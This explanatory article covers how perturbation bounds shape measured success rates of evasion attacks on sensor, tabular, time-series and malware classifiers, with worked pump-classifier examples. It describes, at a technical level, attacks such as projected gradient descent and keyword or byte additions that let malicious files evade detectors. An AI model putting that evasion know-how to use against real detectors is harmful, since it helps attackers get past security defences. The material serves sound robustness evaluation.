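# Perturbation bounds in adversarial attacks on non-image models: how they set the success rate, how to choose them and how to report them

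## What a perturbation bound is

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning classifier is a deliberate change to an input that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. A perturbation bound is the largest change that a test of such attacks allows. A success rate means little without the bound. If an attack fools a classifier on 90% of inputs by shifting every sensor reading by a fifth, an engineer can conclude almost nothing about an attacker who can shift readings by only a thousandth. Image researchers have customary bounds, but people who test classifiers on sensor signals, power-grid measurements or bank transactions have to choose and defend their own.

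### The attack and the attacker

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, such as "fault" or "normal" to a set of pump readings, or "fraud" or "legitimate" to a payment. A training algorithm fits the function to labelled examples, and an operator then runs it on new inputs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks by which of these two stages they target. The adversary tampers with training in a poisoning attack, and alters the inputs to an already trained model in an evasion attack. Tests with a perturbation bound usually test evasion.

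An attacker adds a perturbation δ to an original input x, so the classifier receives x + δ. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) counts x + δ as an adversarial example if it lies within a distance ε of x and the classifier mislabels it. The distance ε is the perturbation bound, also called the "budget" or "radius". The definition assumes, as the paper states, that a change this small does not alter the true label. If the change turns a legitimate payment into a fraudulent one, for example, a classifier that changes its label to match is correct.

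The bound is one part of a threat model, the stated assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can change. An attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one. With malware, defenders may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker sees none of the internals and can at best submit inputs and read the outputs.

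### Four ways to measure a change

A norm is a rule that turns a list of changes into a single size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general form, ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), which yields the ℓ1 norm at p = 1 and the ℓ2 norm at p = 2. The ℓ∞ and ℓ0 norms have definitions of their own. Take an input with three features on a common scale and a perturbation of (0.3, −0.4, 0):

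| Norm | What it measures | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | largest change to any feature | larger of 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.4 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | √(0.09 + 0.16) | 0.5 |
| ℓ1 | sum of absolute changes | 0.3 + 0.4 | 0.7 |
| ℓ0 | number of features changed | two features | 2 |

This perturbation is within a bound of 0.45 under ℓ∞ but exceeds it under ℓ2 and ℓ1, so "ε = 0.45" is incomplete without the norm. An ℓ0 count also depends on what counts as one change. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changes, but another tester might count each value separately.

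### What counts as a success

Suppose a classifier labels eight of ten test inputs correctly, and an attack within some bound makes it mislabel four of those eight. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct inputs that the attack turns into errors, here 4/8, or 50%. Robust error is the share of all test inputs that the classifier mislabels under attack, here 6/10, or 60%, because the two inputs it already had wrong also count. Robust accuracy is the remaining 40%.

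The two original errors belong in robust error because *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) counts every input that the model gets wrong under some perturbation of size up to ε, including zero. Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy (accuracy with no attack) times one minus the success rate, which here is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

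A paper that reports the 60% as a success rate can mislead readers. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025), which studies classifiers that recognise radio transmitters, divides the number of mislabelled signals by the number of all test signals. The success rate formula in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) also averages over the whole dataset. Counted this way, an attack that does nothing scores 20% on the ten inputs. Carlini and Wagner make the equivalent point about distances, noting that against a classifier that is only 80% accurate, the easiest attack needs a change of zero on 20% of inputs.

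*SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks through the audio input of multimodal models, leaves out inputs that the model gets wrong before the attack, so that the model's own mistakes do not inflate the success rate. *SAIPAS* (2025), on radar target recognition, uses the same ratio and lists two other names for it, "fooling rate" and "error rate", the second of which is easy to confuse with robust error.

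*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports both measures, and there is a case for doing so. Suppose another classifier labels only four of the ten inputs correctly and loses none of them to the attack. Its robust error is also 60%, but the attack success rate is 0%. An operator who wants to know how often the system will be wrong under attack needs the robust error. Someone who wants to know what the attacker adds needs the success rate. The two are easy to mix up because they are sometimes equal. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) note in their review of 53 studies, *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, that success rate and robust accuracy sum to one only if the attack starts exclusively from correctly classified inputs. In the first example they sum to 90%.

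Estimating the success rate from the fall in accuracy introduces a smaller error. If the attack also runs on inputs the model already got wrong, it can push some of them back to the right label. If it corrects one of the two original errors, the number of correct answers falls from eight to five instead of four, so the estimate is 3/8 instead of 4/8. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) checked an approximation with this weakness for 36 models and 19 attacks and found it too low by about 3 percentage points on average.

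### Bounded attacks and minimum-norm attacks

A bounded attack takes a fixed ε and searches within that bound for a change to each input that causes a misclassification. It returns one altered input for each original, and the tester records whether the classifier gets the altered input wrong. Testing a different ε generally requires another run.

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, without a preset ε, so it returns a distance for every input it fools. Szegedy and colleagues, who first drew attention to adversarial examples in image classifiers, posed the problem as minimising the squared ℓ2 distance between the original and altered images, subject to the classifier giving the altered image the attacker's chosen label and the pixel values staying in the valid range.

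If a minimum-norm attack on the eight correctly classified inputs returns distances of 0.02, 0.05, 0.06, 0.09, 0.15, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the tester can apply any bound afterwards. The attack succeeds on four of the eight inputs at ε = 0.1 and on six at ε = 0.2. Repeating this count for every ε gives the data for a robustness curve, which plots robust error against the bound. The tester shouldn't quote the success rate of the unbounded search. Carlini and colleagues point out that this rate should always be 100%, since an attacker with no limit can replace the input with a member of another class. They recommend reporting the mean or median distance instead, and the median here is 0.12.

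Either kind of attack can miss a perturbation that exists. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, and that an attack gives only an upper limit on it. A measured success rate is therefore a lower limit, because a better search within the same bound might succeed more often. Likewise, the smallest perturbation may be smaller than the one a minimum-norm attack returns.

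Projected gradient descent enforces the bound after every step. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses this attack for both training and testing. The attack starts at a random point within the allowed set around x and computes the gradient of the classifier's loss. The loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, and its gradient shows whether increasing or decreasing each feature would raise it. The attack moves every feature a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. If the step has carried the input outside the allowed set, the attack projects it back to the nearest point inside, then computes the gradient again and repeats the cycle. The projection clips each feature's change to between −ε and +ε under an ℓ∞ bound, and shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is ε under an ℓ2 bound. With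 ε = 0.25, the earlier perturbation of (0.3, −0.4, 0) becomes (0.25, −0.25, 0) in the ℓ∞ case and (0.15, −0.2, 0) in the ℓ2 case.

The perturbation bound limits how much an attack may change an input, while the number of steps and restarts determines how thoroughly the attack searches within that limit. Mądry and colleagues attacked one of their trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with ε fixed at 8 levels of pixel intensity. The network's accuracy was 56.1% against a single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8% against twenty.

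### Where the image bounds came from

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, fixes its ℓ∞ bound at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and at 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The denominator is 255 because an 8-bit image stores each colour value of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. A bound of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every value by up to eight levels, about 3% of the full range.

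*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave an early argument for bounding the largest change. An 8-bit format discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not respond to a perturbation too small for the sensor or the file to register. One demonstration in the paper used ε = 0.007, the size of the smallest bit of the image encoding after the network's conversion to real numbers. The argument is good, but it justifies a bound of only about one level (1/255), and bounds of four or eight levels are now customary.

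Researchers otherwise justify their bounds by appealing to human vision. Mądry and colleagues choose the allowed perturbations in image classification to capture perceptual similarity, and Croce and colleagues adopt thresholds from the literature because the true label should stay the same within them. Risse and colleagues trace the usual CIFAR-10 values to the 8-bit colour channels and add that, as far as they know, nobody has given reasons for the exact choices.

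A bound justified by appeal to vision can still allow changes that people see. In the human trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), observers identified perturbed images more than 80% of the time at 8/255. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, does not call its perturbations imperceptible at that bound or at larger ones. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) also doesn't claim that changes at 8/255 are invisible, though on one learned measure of visual difference they were about as large as the change from a harmless two-pixel crop and resize.

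The level at which a perturbation becomes noticeable depends on the image. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election-security experts examined physical adversarial examples and decided by majority vote which levels counted as imperceptible: 16/255 under ℓ∞, 2 under ℓ2 and 20 under ℓ1. The ℓ∞ level is twice the 8/255 at which observers in the other study usually noticed something. A better justification for 8/255 is probably that it preserves the label, since someone who notices speckle on a photograph of a dog still sees a dog.

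### Why the custom does not carry over

The image bounds depend on every pixel value having the same unit and the same fixed range, so that a single number limits them all in the same way. They also depend on a person being able to recognize what the altered image shows.

Temperatures in a table share a unit, but the same change can matter more for one reading than for another. Two degrees hardly matters to a furnace but may ruin the contents of a vaccine refrigerator. No file format fixes the range of temperatures, so a bound of "8/255 of the range" would depend on which readings happened to be in the dataset. Scaling the features is a separate decision. Inspecting the values doesn't help much either, because a person needs to know about the refrigerator to say whether the difference between 4 °C and 6 °C matters.

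A change to a transaction or a loan application can have a small norm and still alter the true label or make the record impossible. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of changing an applicant's employment status from "employed" to "unemployed". This change has an ℓ0 size of 1, the smallest possible, but it may well justify rejecting the loan, in which case the true label has changed and the classifier is right to change its prediction. Records also contain fields that an attacker cannot change, such as a date of birth, and fields that depend on each other. If total debt no longer equals mortgage debt plus credit-card debt, the record is infeasible, meaning that it could not occur in the real system, however small the numerical change.

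Of these, a voltage trace is the most like an image, because it is a long row of measurements in one unit. But 8/255 of a 230-volt supply is about 7 volts, and whether that is small depends on the meter's accuracy and on what the connected equipment tolerates. An engineer could look for the change in a plot of the trace, but its visibility would depend on the vertical scale. In the radio-fingerprint study, the size of a perturbation is the ratio of its power to the signal's power, in decibels, rather than a bound borrowed from pixels. A perturbation at −20 dB has 1% of the signal's power. This measure suits a waveform, but the tester still has to say how large a ratio an attacker could plausibly achieve.

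## Why attack success rises with the bound

An attack succeeds on an input if some perturbation within the bound carries it across the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from the right label to a wrong one. Inputs lie at different distances from that boundary, so a larger bound lets the attacker move more of them across it.

### The robustness curve

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed treating robust error as a function of the bound instead of measuring it at a single value. For a classifier f and a distance d, the curve is

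R(ε) = P(there is an x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y),

where x is a randomly drawn input and y its true label. R(ε) is therefore the probability that at least one point within ε of the input gets a wrong label.

Risse and colleagues describe the same curve as a distribution of distances. Every input has a shortest distance to a wrong answer, which is zero if the classifier already mislabels it, and R(ε) is the share of inputs whose distance is at most ε. For the ten test inputs in the earlier example, the curve starts at 20% and reaches 60% at ε = 0.1, 80% at ε = 0.2 and 100% at ε = 0.7, the largest distance. Some papers, such as *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), instead plot robust accuracy, the share of inputs whose distance exceeds ε, which falls as the bound grows.

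Worst-case error can never fall as the bound grows, because raising the bound adds perturbations to the allowed set and removes none. If a perturbation of size 0.08 makes the classifier mislabel an input, that perturbation is allowed at both ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. An input that is vulnerable at one bound is therefore vulnerable at every larger one. The worst-case attack success rate can't fall either, because it is computed over the same initially correct inputs at every bound. This holds for any classifier and any data, though both rates can stay flat over a long range of bounds. It applies only to the best possible attack, and a measured curve may even dip because a real attack can miss perturbations.

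Göpfert and colleagues also define a "margin curve", the fraction of inputs whose predicted label changes under some perturbation within ε, whether or not the original prediction was right. Like the attack success rate, it starts at zero, but its denominator is all inputs, and it counts inputs that move from a wrong label to the right one.

### How far a linear classifier is from an error

For most classifiers, nobody can compute these distances exactly, but a short formula gives them for a linear classifier. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, then adds the results and a constant b to get a score, w·x + b. The sign of the score determines the label. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, the sum of each feature's change times its weight. To flip the label, the attacker has to move the score past zero, which means changing it by at least |w·x + b|.

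How far a perturbation of size ε can move the score depends on the norm:

| Norm of the bound | The attacker's best perturbation | Largest change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | move every feature by ε in the harmful direction | ε times the sum of the absolute weights, ε‖w‖₁ |
| ℓ2 | move each feature in proportion to its weight | ε times the Euclidean length of the weights, ε‖w‖₂ |
| ℓ1 | spend the whole change on the feature with the largest absolute weight | ε times that weight, ε‖w‖∞ |

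In each row, the norm that measures the weights differs from the norm that measures the perturbation, except for ℓ2, which pairs with itself. Mathematicians call the partner the dual norm. For an ℓp bound it is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖ₚ‖w‖q, shows that no perturbation can do better than the last column, and Risse and colleagues give the perturbation that achieves it. Setting the largest change equal to the required one gives the smallest perturbation that brings the input to the boundary:

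smallest ‖δ‖ₚ = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖q.

Suppose a linear model has weights of 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1, and an input has a score of 0.6. The absolute weights sum to 1, so the ℓ∞ distance to a score of zero is 0.6. The attacker lowers the first feature, raises the second and lowers the third, each by 0.6, which reduces the score by 0.36, 0.18 and 0.06. Under ℓ1, the distance is 1, and the attacker lowers only the first feature, which has the largest weight. The ℓ2 distance is the score divided by the ℓ2 norm of the weights, 0.6/0.678, or about 0.88.

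### A pump-fault classifier

An invented example shows how these distances produce a curve. An engineer trains a linear classifier to label a pump "normal" or "faulty" from 25 features, such as vibration at several frequencies, pressure and temperature. The engineer divides each feature by its standard deviation within a class, so one standardised unit equals one standard deviation. The features vary independently and every weight is 0.2.

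To treat both classes at once, we can give a score a positive sign if it is on the correct side of the boundary and a negative sign if it is on the wrong side. The variance of this correct-side score is 25 × 0.2² = 1. Suppose that readings from each class lie on average 0.4 standard deviations to their own side on every feature. The mean score is then 25 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 2. The classifier mislabels an input when its correct-side score is below zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, written N(2,1), this happens with probability Φ(−2), or 2.3%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

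Under an ℓ∞ bound, the attacker can lower the score by ε times the sum of the weights, which is 5ε. Every input that scores below 5ε is vulnerable, so the robust error is Φ(5ε − 2). Under ℓ2 the multiplier is the Euclidean length of the weights, which is 1, and under ℓ1 it is the largest weight, which is 0.2, so the robust errors are Φ(ε − 2) and Φ(0.2ε − 2).

| ε | Robust error under ℓ∞ | Under ℓ2 | Under ℓ1 |
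|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| 0.2 | 15.9% | 3.6% | 2.5% |
| 0.3 | 30.9% | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| 0.4 | 50.0% | 5.5% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 6.7% | 2.9% |

These values include errors that the classifier makes without an attack, which the attack success rate excludes. At ε = 0.3 under ℓ∞, the robust error is 30.85% and the clean error is 2.28%, so the attack changes the prediction from right to wrong on 28.57% of all inputs. The classifier labels 97.72% of inputs correctly without the attack, so the success rate is 28.57/97.72, or 29.2%.

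The gap between the columns is large because a bound of 0.3 allows much more change under some norms than others. The ℓ∞ attacker may shift each of the 25 readings by 0.3 standard deviations, while the ℓ1 attacker may shift them by only 0.3 standard deviations in total. An input with the average score of 2 reaches the boundary if every reading moves by 0.4 standard deviations in the harmful direction. This perturbation has a size of 0.4 under ℓ∞, 2 under ℓ2 and 10 under ℓ1. An attacker who controls a single sensor would have to move it by 10 standard deviations to reach the boundary.

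For this classifier, an ℓ∞ bound of ε gives the same error as an ℓ2 bound of 5ε or an ℓ1 bound of 25ε. Risse and colleagues prove that, for any linear classifier, changing the norm stretches or compresses the curve without changing its shape. The stretching factor depends on the weights, so a tester can't reuse the factors of 5 and 25 for another model.

Göpfert and colleagues show that at any ε, a classifier's ℓ∞ curve lies on or above its ℓ2 and ℓ1 curves. A perturbation whose ℓ1 or ℓ2 size is at most ε changes no single feature by more than ε, so the ℓ∞ bound allows it too. A classifier that withstands every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 0.3 therefore withstands every ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbation of up to 0.3. The reverse does not hold, as the pump's 30.9% and 2.6% show.

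When the decision boundary is curved, changing the norm can also change the shape of the success-rate curve. Göpfert and colleagues construct an example with a parabola as the boundary and every data point at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from it. Under ℓ2, the success rate stays at zero until ε = 1 and then jumps to 100%. The same points lie at various ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances from the boundary, so the success rate under those norms rises in several steps.

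### How the number of features enters

The pump classifier is fairly accurate because it adds up 25 weak signals. Random variation in independent features partly cancels in the sum, but an attacker can shift every feature so that the sum moves in one direction. With d equally weighted features, the random spread of the sum grows in proportion to √d, while the attacker's effect on it grows in proportion to d.

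We can isolate this effect by keeping the clean error at 2.3% and spreading the classifier's weight evenly over different numbers of features. With d features, each weight is 1/√d, the absolute weights sum to √d, and the robust error under ℓ∞ is Φ(√d·ε − 2). At ε = 0.3, this error is 8.1% with 4 features, 30.9% with 25 and 84.1% with 100. The ℓ2 figure stays at 4.5%, and the ℓ1 figure falls slightly, from 3.2% to 2.4%, because each feature has a smaller weight. Classifiers with the same clean accuracy can therefore have very different attack success rates at the same ℓ∞ bound because they use different numbers of features.

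Features affect the success rate here only through their weights, so adding a sensor with zero weight doesn't change it. If all the weight is on one feature, the three norms give identical curves, as Göpfert and colleagues show for a classifier of this kind.

*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) gives a proof for a classifier that makes no errors before the attack. Each of d features is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the true label depends on whether their sum exceeds d/2. The classifier applies this rule exactly, yet its robust error under an ℓ∞ bound of ε is at least 1 − 1/(4dε²). At ε = 0.1, the formula guarantees an error of at least 75% with 100 features and 97.5% with 1,000. The guarantee is loose. With 25 features it guarantees nothing, although a normal approximation to the sum puts the actual error at about 92%. The example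 is extreme because there is no gap between the two classes and many inputs have sums close to d/2.

### Why the curve is steep in the middle

The slope of a robustness curve at ε is the density of inputs whose nearest error is at distance ε. Most pump readings have scores near 2, so most ℓ∞ distances are near 0.4, and the curve is steepest there. Raising the bound from 0.35 to 0.45 increases the robust error from 40% to 60%. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 adds only 4.4 percentage points, because few readings lie that close to the boundary. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 1.7 points, because almost every reading is already vulnerable.

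A tester who picks a bound on the steep part of the curve has to justify it closely, because an equally reasonable bound could give a very different rate. On the flat parts, the exact choice matters less. But a low rate at a small bound is weak evidence of the rate at twice that bound. The pump's error, for example, is 6.7% at ε = 0.1, 15.9% at 0.2 and 50% at 0.4.

The curve does not always start flat. In the uniform example, it is steepest at ε = 0 and then levels off, because the inputs are densest at the decision boundary. Training can also change the curve's shape. Risse and colleagues examined image classifiers trained with a combination of adversarial training, which fits the model to attacked inputs, and a method that pushes the decision boundary away from the data. On two of the datasets, the slope changed at about the bound used in training. They suggest that the models may have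 overfitted to that bound, leaving many inputs only slightly farther than that from the decision boundary. If so, a model would look robust when tested at the training bound, but its error could be much higher at a slightly larger one.

### Steps in the curves of tree ensembles

Many classifiers for tables of operational data are tree ensembles, such as random forests and boosted trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as "is the temperature below 60.25?", and ends in a leaf that holds a number. The ensemble adds up the numbers from all its trees, and the sign of the sum determines the label. If a perturbation doesn't move any feature across a threshold, every tree ends in the same leaf as before and the sum doesn't change.

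Suppose an ensemble gives an input a score of 1.5. Crossing the nearest harmful threshold, 0.1 away, lowers the score to 0.5, and crossing a second one, 0.25 away, lowers it to −0.5. An attacker with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.09 cannot lower the score, and one with a bound of 0.24 can lower it no further than one with a bound of 0.1. At 0.25, the attacker can make the score negative and flip the label. With a linear classifier, every increase in the bound would let the attacker lower the score a little more.

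Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, use this property to find the smallest perturbation exactly. If the trees contain K different thresholds for a feature, the thresholds divide its values into K + 1 intervals, and the prediction depends only on which interval the value falls in. The smallest change that moves the value into a new interval ends just inside that interval's nearer edge. Each feature therefore has at most K + 1 distances to consider, and the search for the smallest perturbation covers finitely many combinations.

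They write this choice as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Each threshold question has one such variable, which records its answer. Constraints keep the answers consistent (a temperature below 50 is also below 60), select exactly one leaf in each tree and require the total score to change sign. A standard solver then minimises the distance. The problem is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast on every ensemble, but the solver handled their ordinary models. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) compares this method with Veritas, a faster method that searches a graph of the leaves.

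These finite lists of distances produce visible steps in a robustness curve if many inputs share them. Suppose a logger records every feature in steps of 0.5 and the training software places each threshold halfway between two recorded values. The distance from an input to any threshold is then 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and so on. Under ℓ∞, the distance needed to cross several thresholds in different features is the largest of the individual distances, so it is also one of these values. The curve is flat from 0.25 up to 0.75, then jumps. A tester will find the same success rate at ε = 0.3 and ε = 0.7, but may find very different rates at ε = 0.74 and ε = 0.76. If the features vary continuously, the distances differ from input to input, and the curve over a large test set looks smooth even though each input's score changes in jumps.

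Features that can only be 0 or 1 are the extreme case. Kantchelian and colleagues note that any change to such a feature has an ℓ∞ size of 1, so the ℓ∞ curve changes only at ε = 1. The ℓ1 size is the number of features changed, so the natural choice is to bound that number.

Their experiments also show that clean accuracy poorly predicts the rest of the curve. They trained several classifiers to tell handwritten 2s from 6s and measured the smallest perturbation that changed each model's prediction on 100 images that all the models labelled correctly. The boosted trees and the random forest had test errors of 0.25% and 0.20%, comparable to the most accurate of the other models, but needed the smallest perturbations under all four norms. Retraining the boosted trees on images with up to 28 altered pixels raised the number of pixels an attacker had to change but reduced the perturbation needed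 under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

### Curves measured on malware and time series

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013; republished online in 2017) includes an early curve of attack success against the bound for non-image data. The result is too old to show how well current malware detectors work, but it illustrates the linear argument on real files. The detectors classified PDF files as malicious or legitimate by counting about 100 keywords that mark objects in the file's structure. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, because removal could corrupt the file. The bound was the number of added keywords, from 0 to 50, which is an ℓ1 bound. For each bound, the curve gives the share of malicious files that a detector missed when its threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate files.

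A linear detector missed almost every malicious file after only 5 to 10 keyword additions. As the dual norm predicts for an ℓ1 bound, the attack kept adding the keyword with the most useful weight, usually "/Linearized", until its count reached the cap of 100, and then moved to the next. A non-linear support vector machine, which can draw a curved boundary, was harder to evade. The neural networks looked even more robust, but mostly because the search stalled where their scores were nearly flat. The attack evaded the networks far more often when it was also steered towards files that resembled legitimate ones.

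Later malware tests also bound the attack by a count. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) attacks a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. It plots the evasion rate against the number of bytes added, and the attack succeeded on 60% of the malicious programs. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes an Android malware competition in which the organisers measured each detector after 0, 25, 50 and 100 changes to a list of 1,461,078 yes-or-no features. These measurements give four points on a curve, although the result at 100 changes decided the winner.

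*Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (2026) reports a much flatter curve. With 100 iterations and a step size of 0.01, the attack success rate was 2.61% at a bound of 0.005, 2.85% at 0.05 and 3.51% at 0.20. Increasing the bound fortyfold added less than one percentage point. Either few inputs lie within 0.20 of an error or the attack fails to find the perturbations that exist, and we can't tell which from the curve alone.

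The same paper varied the number of iterations at a bound of 0.20, with a smaller step of 0.005. The success rate was 2.84% after 10 iterations and 3.51% after 50, and it stayed at 3.51% up to 200. If each iteration moves a feature by at most one step, 10 iterations can move it by at most 0.05, well short of the 0.20 bound. That would explain why the success rate after 10 iterations almost matches the 2.85% at a bound of 0.05.

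An attack on a forecasting model enlarges the forecast error instead of flipping a label, because the model has no decision boundary. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) raised the bound from 5% to 20% of the original values, and the mean squared error grew under every attack. The nesting argument applies here too, because the worst forecast within a larger bound is at least as bad as the worst within a smaller one.

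A detector can also be designed so that attack success doesn't rise with the bound. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, explain that linear detectors and ordinary neural networks begin by summing the contributions of an app's features, so harmless additions can cancel evidence of malice. If the malicious features contribute 3 and each harmless one contributes −0.5, seven additions bring a linear score to −0.5 and the detector classifies the app as harmless. Their detector replaces the sum with the largest value in each position of its internal representation, and its final stage never lowers the score when one of those values rises. Adding any number of features therefore cannot reduce the score.

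None of the five families of attacks in their tests evaded this detector. Its worst-case curve against additions stays flat at the share of malware it misses without any attack. Earlier detectors with this property were less accurate because they could no longer treat harmless features as evidence that an app was benign. One study cited by Herzog and colleagues found that the detection rate dropped by about 13%. Herzog and colleagues report that their own design largely avoids this loss. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who removes or disguises the malicious features.

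## Choosing the units and the distance in which the bound is stated

A tester has to choose the units of the bound before its size, because the same ε can be a negligible change in one unit and an impossible one in another. Suppose the pump's temperature readings in the training data run from 0 to 100 °C, with a standard deviation of 4 °C. A bound of 0.1 could then mean 0.1 °C if it is stated in degrees, 0.4 °C if in standard deviations, or 10 °C if as a fraction of the range.

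### What a bound of 0.1 means to an engineer

Most software rescales features before passing them to a classifier. Min-max scaling maps a feature's smallest training value to 0 and its largest to 1, so a bound of ε in scaled units equals ε times the feature's range in raw units. If the feature is standardised instead, a bound of ε equals ε times its standard deviation in raw units.

| Units of the bound | Temperature change at ε = 0.1 | After one faulty reading of 500 °C |
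|---|---|---|
| raw (°C) | 0.1 °C | 0.1 °C |
| min-max scaled | 10 °C | 50 °C |
| standardised | 0.4 °C | about 0.6 °C |

The last column assumes one faulty reading in about 10,000. That reading stretches the range to 500 °C, which multiplies the min-max bound by five, and raises the standard deviation from 4 to 5.9 °C. With only 1,000 readings, the standard deviation would rise to about 14 °C, so standardising reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021) standardise their data, citing the usual advice for data with outliers, and point out that standardised features can still have very different ranges.

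A bound in raw units is the easiest to check, because an engineer can compare a limit such as 0.4 °C with the sensor's data sheet or with the drift found at the last calibration. But a change of 0.1 °C isn't comparable to a change of 0.1 bar or 0.1 mm/s, so the bound needs a separate limit for each kind of feature.

A min-max bound is a fraction of each feature's range in the training data. This makes sense for a valve that moves between 0% and 100% open, but less sense for a temperature whose extremes come from a single cold start. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) scales the numerical features of eleven datasets this way and tests the same bounds, from 0.01 to 1, on all of them. At ε = 0.3, an attacker could move the pump's temperature by 30 °C, or 7.5 standard deviations. At ε = 1, an ℓ∞ attacker can replace any reading with any other in the range.

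A standardised bound compares the perturbation with ordinary variation, which helps in judging whether a change would stand out, but it is a poor guide to what an attacker can do. If a thermostat held the temperature within 0.1 °C throughout the training period, the standard deviation is tiny, but someone who has tampered with the sensor can still shift the reading by 5 °C. The tester also has to state which standard deviation the bound uses. The pump example uses the standard deviation within a class, whereas scaling software normally uses that of the whole training set, which includes the difference between the classes. With equal numbers of normal and faulty readings, that would make the temperature's standard deviation 4.3 °C instead of 4 °C.

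No single factor converts a min-max bound on several features into a standardised one. Suppose a vibration feature has a range of 10 mm/s and a standard deviation of 2 mm/s. A min-max bound of 0.1 lets this feature move by 1 mm/s, or half a standard deviation, but the same bound could let a temperature feature move by 2.5 standard deviations.

The choice of units can decide the result of a test. At a standardised ℓ∞ bound of 0.1, the pump classifier's robust error was 6.7%. If all 25 features had ranges of 25 standard deviations, as the temperature does, a min-max bound of 0.1 would let the attacker lower the score by 12.5. The average score is 2, so almost every reading would be vulnerable.

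### Bounds applied after preprocessing

Preprocessing often does more than rescale. If a fraud model receives the natural logarithm of a payment, a bound of 0.1 allows an increase of about 10.5%, which is $10.50 on a payment of $100 and $1,050 on one of $10,000. If the pump classifier receives the average of ten readings, an attacker can raise that average by 0.4 °C by shifting all ten readings by 0.4 °C or one of them by 4 °C. Some software normalises each window of a signal by that window's own values, so the raw size of ε differs between windows.

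Categorical features cause a different problem. One-hot encoding gives each category its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest. Under an ℓ∞ bound of 0.3, an attack can lower the old category's column only to 0.7 and raise another only to 0.3, so the record keeps its old category. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* that two ℓ∞ attacks with this bound never changed a person's race, sex or marital status. They attribute this to the encoding, since neither attack has a rule against such changes. DeepFool, a minimum-norm attack that repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary, had no such bound. Against a neural network trained on income data, it changed the recorded race in 648 of 6,513 records and marital status in 1,096.

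### Matching the distance to the attacker

An ℓ∞ bound suits an attacker or a fault that can shift every channel at once, such as someone who controls the gateway that carries all the pump's readings. An ℓ2 bound allows a large change in one channel if the others change less. For a waveform, it limits the perturbation's energy, as the power ratios in radio studies do.

An ℓ0 bound suits an attacker who has tampered with a few sensors, but it also needs a limit on how much each sensor's reading can change. Without that limit, the attacker could flip any of the pump classifier's predictions by changing one reading. If the attacker can change three readings by up to 2 standard deviations each, the score falls by at most 0.2 × 3 × 2 = 1.2, and the robust error is Φ(1.2 − 2), or 21%.

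*Raw-Curve Quantum Fingerprints* (2026) tests a device authentication system against all three kinds of attack. It scales ε by each feature's standard deviation. Its sparse attack changes up to 200 features, choosing the one with the largest gradient at each step.

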